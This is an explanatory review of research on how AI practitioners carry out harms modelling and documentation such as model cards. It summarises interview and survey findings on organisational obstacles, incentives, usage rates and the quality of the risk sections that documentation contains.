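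The people who can see a harm often have no power over the product. At least nine of the 25 researchers described colleagues overlooking their advice. In one case, a development team disregarded a research group's guidelines when it added facial recognition to tools for the company's staff. The developers reported to a manager outside research, so "they can basically ignore us". Some researchers didn't know whether a product used their work, because teams within the same company had signed non-disclosure agreements. At the streaming company, a team that found a problem in a system it depended on could rarely get the team responsible for that system to treat it as urgent. In the 2022 interviews about FMEA and STPA, the product team's priorities also largely determined which problems got fixed.

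Finally, the work can damage a career. A junior researcher on a face-swapping algorithm had thought about how people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but kept quiet to avoid being "a buzz killer" in front of an excited manager. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made colleagues afraid to tell managers about possible harms. A harm that someone has foreseen may therefore never get onto the list. In a comparison of predicted and recorded harms, it would then look as if nobody had foreseen it.

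Reporting a harm also creates work for the person who reports it. At IBM, 22 of the 35 developers said safeguards made engineering more costly, and nine said they had postponed them because of time pressure. Ashar and colleagues found that telling employees to do assessments because "it's the right thing to do" didn't always motivate them. Their interviewees said practical guidance, public recognition and including the assessments in performance reviews worked better.

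Documentation seems to have an advantage here. Deng and colleagues found that some employers now include good documentation of model evaluations in staff performance targets. A model card also has a clear end, and one team can often write most of it without persuading anybody else to change a product. A harms model can produce a list of requests that other teams are free to refuse. Practitioners could therefore prefer documentation even if they believe harms modelling matters more, but this is a guess, because the interviews at IBM, the streaming company and the research labs didn't compare the two. Documentation also has problems, including unclear ownership, the effort of keeping it up to date and a tendency to become a box-ticking exercise.

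### Assessments that changed something

Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments at the streaming company with formal projects that improved recommendations and search, cuts in the amount of data some systems used, and new safeguards against unintentionally promoting content. They also admit that assessments did not always lead to action or have a visible impact. The study gives no before-and-after figures for any of the improvements, and the company might have made some of them without the assessments.

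This company did several things that would help with the problems above. A trained representative took part in each product team's process from the start of the assessment. The representatives mattered partly because they knew the products well enough to argue for changes. The findings also went into a plan instead of staying on the form. Teams still found it hard to make time for the work until the company included it in its wider priorities.

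Deng, Barocas and Vaughan tried to improve the form. They developed seven versions of a Societal Impact Assessment template with the 25 researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or related work. The last version has 16 questions in four sections on the project's background, its intended uses, its possible impact and plans for mitigation. Researchers can complete the parts on impact in any order, because many participants had moved back and forth between stakeholders and harms. The template covers harm from intended use, accidental misuse and malicious misuse. If researchers can't fix a harm themselves, they write down how they will encourage someone else to do so.

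Fifteen research interns at one large technology company then spent a week using the template on their own projects. They took 81 minutes on average, and 11 went back to it at least once. One intern was developing technology for blind people and had assumed it could do no harm. After filling in the template, this intern found unintended consequences and planned to change the design. The intern was much better placed to make changes than most of the people in these interviews, because the project was unfinished and the intern had some control over it. The study ended before anyone could check whether the change happened.

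Fourteen of the 15 interns agreed that the template could help them draft an impact statement for a paper, and 11 agreed that it added value to the research process. A difference of three people means little, but it suggests that people may value a harms exercise partly because it helps them write a document they need anyway.

Attention from senior people may help too. One of the experts said that answers improved dramatically once researchers knew their manager and some executives would read them. That is one person's impression, and better answers on a form don't necessarily lead to a better product. Senior readers could also make researchers less candid, as happened with the junior researcher who kept quiet in front of a manager. Researchers will probably answer more honestly if the executives reading the forms welcome bad news.

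The IBM developers gave the most concrete examples of changed designs, though Lee and colleagues don't trace them to a formal harms exercise. One team made its agent ask the user to confirm before deleting anything. Another stopped its agent from using a confidential sales database and Google Search together, because it might send private data to the search engine. A third replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps because the agent's behaviour was too hard to reproduce. All three problems threatened the product or the client, so fixing them served the business. The developers also knew that each restriction could make an agent less useful, so a team has a reason to resist safeguards against harms that nobody is paying it to prevent.

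Outside pressure can provide that reason. In several studies in the review, explaining a model's decisions became a priority once customers wanted it, and practitioners used the prospect of regulation to win support from their managers. However, some researchers in the review warn that companies motivated by profit tend to do the work only where it is profitable.

Stopped releases are harder to document. The closest case in the interviews by Deng, Barocas and Vaughan involves a computer vision algorithm that sorted everyone into two genders. The research team didn't want to release it until they had addressed this, but a product manager pressed them to hurry, and the paper doesn't give the outcome. Interviews probably undercount stopped releases, because companies have little reason to let staff discuss abandoned products and the public may never learn that those products existed.

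### Who takes part in these studies

People who consider harms modelling a waste of time are unlikely to agree to an hour-long interview about it. Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already dealt with risks in their products, and acknowledge that this group may be unusually aware of them. If even these developers put harm to society below business risks, typical developers probably do too. But the same bias makes the favourable findings less reliable. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners who evaluate products built on language models, warns that recruiting through professional networks may miss teams that have abandoned formal evaluation. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan tested their template on interns partly because full-time researchers hesitated to commit the time, which suggests that busy teams may be reluctant to do so too.

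Interviews also tend to give one side of a dispute. The researchers who complained that product teams ignored them may be right, but Deng, Barocas and Vaughan did not interview the product teams. A product manager might say that the advice was vague or came the day before launch. Interviewees may also exaggerate how careful they are, or blame the organisation for things they could have changed themselves.

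Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and much of it from large companies. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review included participants from Asia. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) adds some evidence from China, based on interviews with 17 people who did red teaming or closely related work. It too found that organisational resistance and inertia weakened the testing, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed hidden until after release. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Their accounts suggest that these obstacles aren't limited to Western firms, although red teaming is a different exercise from harms modelling.

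The research is also partly out of date, because most of the studies in the review concern older systems that make predictions, such as those that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues call for more work on generative AI and on frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where teams may have different powers and pressures. They also want researchers to spend longer inside companies and return to see what became of earlier findings. The streaming company would be a good place to start, because it already has 107 completed forms and plans based on them. A researcher could check which planned changes reached the product and ask the team what happened to the rest.

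## Surveys of how practitioners use and rate harms modelling and documentation

No published survey appears to have asked practitioners to rate harms modelling and documentation on the same scale. The idea that they rate harms modelling lower is therefore inferred, mostly from how often people say they use related practices, and not all of those figures support it.

The survey closest to a direct comparison covers policy measures and appears in an appendix to *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). People attending a workshop at an AI conference rated how much each of 37 measures would reduce risk over five years. The measures ranged from capability thresholds that trigger a halt to reports of safety incidents, and the instructions told participants to imagine a comprehensive, well-executed version of each. Engineers asked about their own company's harms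 exercise would instead rate the version they know, which may be a rushed one-hour session before a launch.

How often people use a practice also differs from how useful they think it is, and neither shows whether the practice prevents harm. An engineer might write a model card every month because a manager insists, yet consider it worthless. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) turns to education for better ways of testing effectiveness, because education researchers have long had to show whether a teaching method works. None of the surveys of AI practitioners described below measured effects on products.

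### Four surveys and what they asked

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of these, 307 answered the questions for people who had experience developing AI. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product management who use generative AI. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* includes a survey of 86 developers who build software on models that someone else trained. The oldest of the four, *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm*, dates from May and June 2023 and covers American designers of digital products, with or without AI.

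| Survey | Closest result to harms modelling | Result for documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues | Impact assessments among the least used measures; 64.5% of 107 developers said their company does risk and impact assessments | Not named among the most or least used measures |
| Smith and colleagues | 25.4% audit generative AI tools; 14.2% do red teaming | 30.7% build transparency measures, such as documentation |
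| *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* | No question | 2.93 out of 4, seventh of eight practices |
| *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* | 50 of 96 never or only occasionally discuss ethics and harm with their team | No question |

None of the four surveys gives a figure for harms modelling by name. Any comparison with documentation therefore has to use a proxy, and the result depends heavily on the choice of proxy.

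### Impact assessments: rare or common?

In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, people with development experience mostly chose technical measures against ethical risks, such as cleaning data to remove bias, monitoring performance and testing. Ethical and privacy impact assessments, contingency plans and working with experts were among the least used measures. Yet 64.5% of the 107 developers who answered a question about risk and impact assessments said their company conducts them. So did about 53% of requirements analysts, who decide what a system must do, and eight of 13 testers.

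Both results can be true. If two people at a company of 50 engineers do all the assessments, everyone can truthfully say that the company does them, but only those two will list them among their own methods. One requirements analyst said that "another unit is responsible".

The 64.5% figure is also uncertain, because 35 of the survey's 142 developers with AI experience apparently gave no answer. If all 35 worked at companies without assessments, the share would fall to 49%. The developers who said yes also meant different things by an assessment. One described the security team's compliance checks, another wrote "Peer reviews", and a third described looking at past cases for possible pitfalls. Only the third answer sounds like harms modelling. Some testers also reported privacy impact assessments during testing, although these should generally come before a team plans its data collection.

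The survey's ratings of perceived effectiveness cover only ethics work as a whole. About 57% of managers thought their company built ethical principles into its products extremely or moderately effectively, though these managers were partly rating their own work. Of 34 requirements analysts, 20 thought that ethics requirements improved a project's outcome and ten thought that they hindered it. A company that introduces harms modelling will probably meet some resistance of this kind, even from staff who agree with its purpose.

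Surveys in which respondents answer for their whole company can give more favourable results. Moritz College of Law's *RAIM includes at least 14 actions* lists identifying harms to stakeholders among the activities that respondents most often reported for managing AI responsibly. Evaluating regulatory risk and adopting ethics principles were also common, but training employees was much rarer. Such respondents may count work that most of their company's engineers never see. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) surveyed organisations around the world, and Baldwin and colleagues cite related work by its lead researcher on how companies' structures and procedures can make them look better prepared than their practices show.

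### Documentation: popular with managers, neglected by developers

In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 30.7% of people said they build transparency measures such as documentation for data or models, more than twice the share who do red teaming. But red teaming requires a working system and skilled testers, so its low figure is weak evidence about harms modelling.

Other figures in the same results weaken the case for a preference. Testing for bias came to 30.0%, two people fewer than documentation. Asking about the data or model to understand its limitations, which is arguably closer to harms modelling than red teaming is, came to 38.3%. The figures are also hard to apply to development teams, because people qualified for the survey if they used generative AI at work in any form, including an ordinary chatbot. Almost a quarter worked in product marketing, and many respondents may never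 have had a model to document.

The 86 developers rated how often they used eight practices, on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). Documentation had the second-lowest average, at 2.93. Ensuring data quality had the highest, at 3.25, and collecting users' feedback the lowest, at 2.86. These averages are close together, so the ranking matters less than the share of developers who gave documentation low priority, which was between 24% and 34% depending on the type of failure.

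Harms modelling could not appear in this ranking because the survey covered only practices that at least half of 16 developers had mentioned in earlier interviews. Ten had mentioned keeping clear documentation, and three had mentioned working out who the users are and what could be sensitive for them. One of those three wanted to know which marginalised groups might face discrimination.

The count of ten against three is the closest these studies come to comparing the two practices within one group of people, and it favours documentation. But it measures what came up in an hour's conversation, not what people thought of the practices. The interviewer also steered people back to concrete technical failures when they strayed into indirect harms, which would have cut short some of the talk that a harms exercise is meant to produce. Still, the result is consistent with Ziosi and colleagues, who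 write that companies have adopted model cards unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

A direct rating question might not settle the matter either. The same developers rated the importance of eight concerns about AI, from biased output to malicious use, and every average fell between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5. If asked, people would probably say that harms modelling and documentation are both important. Asking how they would divide ten spare hours between the two before a launch would be more informative.

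### What designers say about considering harm

Of the four surveys, only the one of 96 designers was devoted to harm. It did not cover documentation, but it helps show whether people neglect harms work because they don't value it.

Thirty-nine of the designers felt very or extremely confident that they could identify harm from their work, and 20 felt little or no confidence. These ratings are a poor guide to skill, because nobody checked what harms the designers could find. The group with the least experience had the largest share of extremely confident people. *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* suggests that beginners may overestimate themselves, though they may also work on smaller features that can cause harm in fewer ways. Forty-five designers said considering harm was only slightly easy or not easy at all, and 50 said ethics and harm came up in team discussions only occasionally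 or never. Just four discussed them daily.

When asked what stood in their way, 65 designers chose conflicting goals or priorities, 61 a lack of time or resources, and 57 a lack of knowledge or training. One wrote that "timelines don't account for time spent to consider harm". Interviews inside companies had already found most of these obstacles. The listed answers did not include the view that the work is pointless, though designers could have written it in. In the comments described in the article, they complain far more about employers than about the work.

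Seventy of the 96 designers wanted tools or checklists for identifying harm, compared with 42 who wanted formal ethical theory. Even among the 39 confident designers, 24 wanted tools or checklists. Microsoft's harms modelling exercise offers roughly what they asked for. However, an earlier review had found 63 methods for ethical design, and *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* concludes that such methods haven't had enough influence on practice. Designers who choose a checklist in a survey may not go on to use one, because that takes an afternoon that somebody has to approve.

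The sample probably leans towards people who care about harm, since participants volunteered without payment for a survey on the subject and all had at least three years' experience. If half of this group rarely discusses harm at work, the share among designers in general could well be higher.

### Testing the reasons to prefer documentation

There are several plausible reasons why practitioners would rate documentation higher, and the surveys and interviews allow a partial check on each.

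One possible reason to prefer documentation to harms modelling is that it leaves something a manager can see. A product manager told Smith and colleagues about a tool that tracks every request for data, along with the data's licence and collection method. Each approved request gets a number that goes into the product's record, and the team can give that number to security, compliance or accounting staff who have questions. This is convenient, but a harms model also leaves a document, and a company could number its impact assessments just as easily. Visibility therefore explains why people might prefer written work to a conversation, but not why they would prefer a model card to a list of harms.

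A better argument is that anyone can check that a model card exists and has no blank sections, but nobody can observe a harm that was prevented. Suppose the clinic's chatbot would cause one death every ten years on average if the team did nothing. About 90% of years would pass without a death, or about 95% if the team's safeguards halved the risk. A manager looking back on a first year without a death could not tell whether the work had achieved anything.

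This applies only to rare harms. The clinic could measure how long patients wait on the telephone, change its opening hours and show an improvement within a month. A team that wants its harms exercise funded in the next budget might therefore benefit from fixing a common, measurable harm early, even if the rare ones matter more.

Model cards may also be easier to reuse. One card can help thousands of strangers, while the clinic's list of harms would be of little use to a music service. The 86 developers clearly want other people's documentation, since they rated poor documentation and a shortage of staff as their joint biggest challenges, at 4.26 out of 5. Yet they put writing their own near the bottom of their priorities. A good document mainly benefits its readers, but its writer has to do the work, so people can value documentation highly and still avoid producing it. By contrast, the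 team that produces a harms model can use it straight away, though the people it protects may never know it exists.

Regulation supports both harms modelling and documentation. Baldwin and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI laws and standards considered ethics more often in their work. A survey taken at a single moment can't show which came first, and people who already care about ethics may read more about the law. One tester explained the company's assessments by saying "We need to comply with EU laws", so legal pressure can lead to a risk assessment as well as to a model card. But regulators usually see the written result and not the discussion behind it, which gives a company a reason to put its effort into the document.

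The resources a practice needs may matter more than any of these. Smith and colleagues class documentation as a "low-resource" action that individuals can take alone, and audits, bias testing and red teaming as "high-resource" actions that need a team, training or tools. Clear incentives at work were statistically significantly associated with every practice except protecting privacy and building transparency measures. The odds of someone red teaming were about 14 times higher where the organisation had a policy on generative AI. This suggests that people need encouragement to do red teaming but will document without much of it.

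Harms modelling doesn't fit neatly into either class. One person can write a list in an afternoon, but acting on it may require a redesign, a delay or another nurse. One of the product managers said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". For someone in that position, a harms model may delay the product, while a model card only describes it. However, if time and money alone decided which practices teams used, documentation would be far more common than bias testing, and in this survey the two were almost equally common.

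People may also avoid harms work because they don't know what it involves. In the same survey, 76.6% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. One interviewee said that colleagues didn't know what to test or how to think about risk, and asked of a new AI product, "how is it going to harm people?" Harms modelling has a published procedure, just as a model card has headings to fill in, but a product manager who has never heard of the procedure won't have that guidance.

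### How documentation could reduce harm

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) analyses 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with evidence about documentation in practice. It identifies four ways in which documentation could help:

- It tells people how to use a system responsibly.
- It helps people work together on risks.
- It encourages the writers to think about ethics.
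- It improves how an organisation develops and governs AI in general.

For the clinic, the first might be a line in the supplier's model card warning that accuracy falls when people write in a second language. The clinic could then send those messages straight to a nurse. The second might be a shared page where a nurse corrects an engineer's guess about how patients describe chest pain. The fourth might be a dated record of why the medical director accepted a risk, which would help a successor decide whether to accept it again.

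When documentation encourages its writers to think about risks, it amounts to harms modelling. Someone who fills in a "Risks" section and considers who could get hurt has begun the exercise. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which datasheets, designed to make data collection more transparent, also helped people notice ethical concerns. A survey would record this as a benefit of documentation rather than of harms modelling.

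Documentation could work in these ways, but each can fail. For example, a warning does nothing if the clinic never reads it. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* lists obstacles that would also hold back a harms exercise, including weak incentives, too few resources and poor fit with daily work. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a non-profit organisation, advises companies to be realistic about their capacity, find out what readers need, put the essential details first and regularly check progress against specific criteria. The last piece of advice is the most useful for comparing practices. Counting how many customers changed their plans after reading a model card, for instance, has much more to do with preventing harm than counting how many cards are complete.

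### Empty sections and absent readers

In 2024 only about 14% of the model cards on Hugging Face had a section on risks or limitations, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why, using interviews with 17 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms. Nine of them also let the researchers examine their documents.

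Some developers chose what to report by how easy it was to measure. One would pick "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document", and considered toxicity and bias far too hard. Another tested a model for bias with FairFace, a well-known benchmark, partly because it was simple to add to the code. The same developer left hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) out of the model card because other companies rarely reported them, even though they might matter more than bias.

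Commercial pressure had the same effect. A developer at a start-up thought measuring hallucinations or bias was technically possible but said the company was putting efficiency first because that sells. Another asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Others assumed it was someone else's job. One saw no need to report bias in a model trained on public data, since anyone could look at the data, and guessed that other people were probably checking it.

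Compliance for show can involve lying as well as leaving things out. Baldwin and colleagues asked AI researchers what they consider when writing ethics statements for papers. One of the 12 who answered said "Honestly I lie", and explained that the statement was always a variation on the same two sentences denying any risk. An anonymous survey can't show how many others do the same. Half of the researchers who reported on their difficulties with these statements complained of unclear guidelines, so at least some poor statements probably come from confusion.

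Kroll and colleagues make the broader criticism that model-focused documentation and similar audits are "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", which people perform without considering how they lead to safety. They also warn about organisations that manage risk as an end in itself. Harms modelling is open to the same criticism, because a team can fill in severity scores as mechanically as it fills in a model card, and nobody has validated those scores against the harms that followed.

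Readers give developers little reason to improve their documentation. One developer interviewed by Tang and colleagues had documented ethical considerations at length but never received feedback on the bias and limitations section. Another, whose team had done red teaming and removed content whose owners had opted out, said of readers, "they don't find it necessary". People who wanted to use a third developer's models often skipped the documentation and asked questions on Discord instead.

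This is hard to reconcile with the 86 developers who ranked poor documentation among their biggest problems. The most likely explanation is that readers want documentation but don't get the kind they need. One developer interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* complained that published test results often have little to do with the task at hand. Someone building a medical product gains nothing from reading that a language model may make mistakes, but might study the section closely if it gave the error rate for medical questions.

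Readers outside the development team have different needs. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024) considers documents meant for them, such as Use Case Cards, which help policymakers and others judge how risky an application is. It notes that earlier research concentrated on proposing new documents, studying their use inside technology companies and examining the values in their wording. Because regulators and campaigners also rely on these documents, evidence from developers alone can't show whether documentation works.

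### Can a record be good if nobody first worked out the harms?

A team can accurately document its training data, licence and test scores without considering who might be harmed, and those facts are useful to other developers. But it does need to consider potential harms to write the section on risks.

Tang and colleagues reproduce two such sections. The first is a list of general warnings, for example that the model may contain stereotypes, make errors or produce irrelevant output. Nearly all of them would apply to any language model. An academic developer explained that without a structured evaluation, the most a team could write was that models are prone to hallucination and that users shouldn't rely on them.

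The second section came from a team that had support from its organisation and had investigated its model, which could interpret images. The team gave the model photographs of people and asked it to write a CV, a dating profile or an account of a recent arrest for each person, then looked for differences by gender and race. The team also did red teaming and reported that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked, a finding the clinic could act on.

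This example shows the value of testing, but the testers first had to choose those three requests. A CV, a dating profile and an arrest are situations in which a stereotype could deprive someone of a job, a relationship or their freedom, so the testers must already have had some idea of who could be hurt and how. They had done part of the work of harms modelling, though they may not have called it that.

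Research on datasheets suggests that a heading can prompt developers to think about harms as they write. In the experiment with health products, people who first read stories about possible harms filled in broader model cards. But a heading provides no method for identifying harms, and a developer working alone may not have the knowledge to do it. One developer in the study by Tang and colleagues called predicting misuse a "speculative guess", and learned from the company's lawyers that people misused models in ways the developer had not considered. Those conversations could greatly improve the model card.
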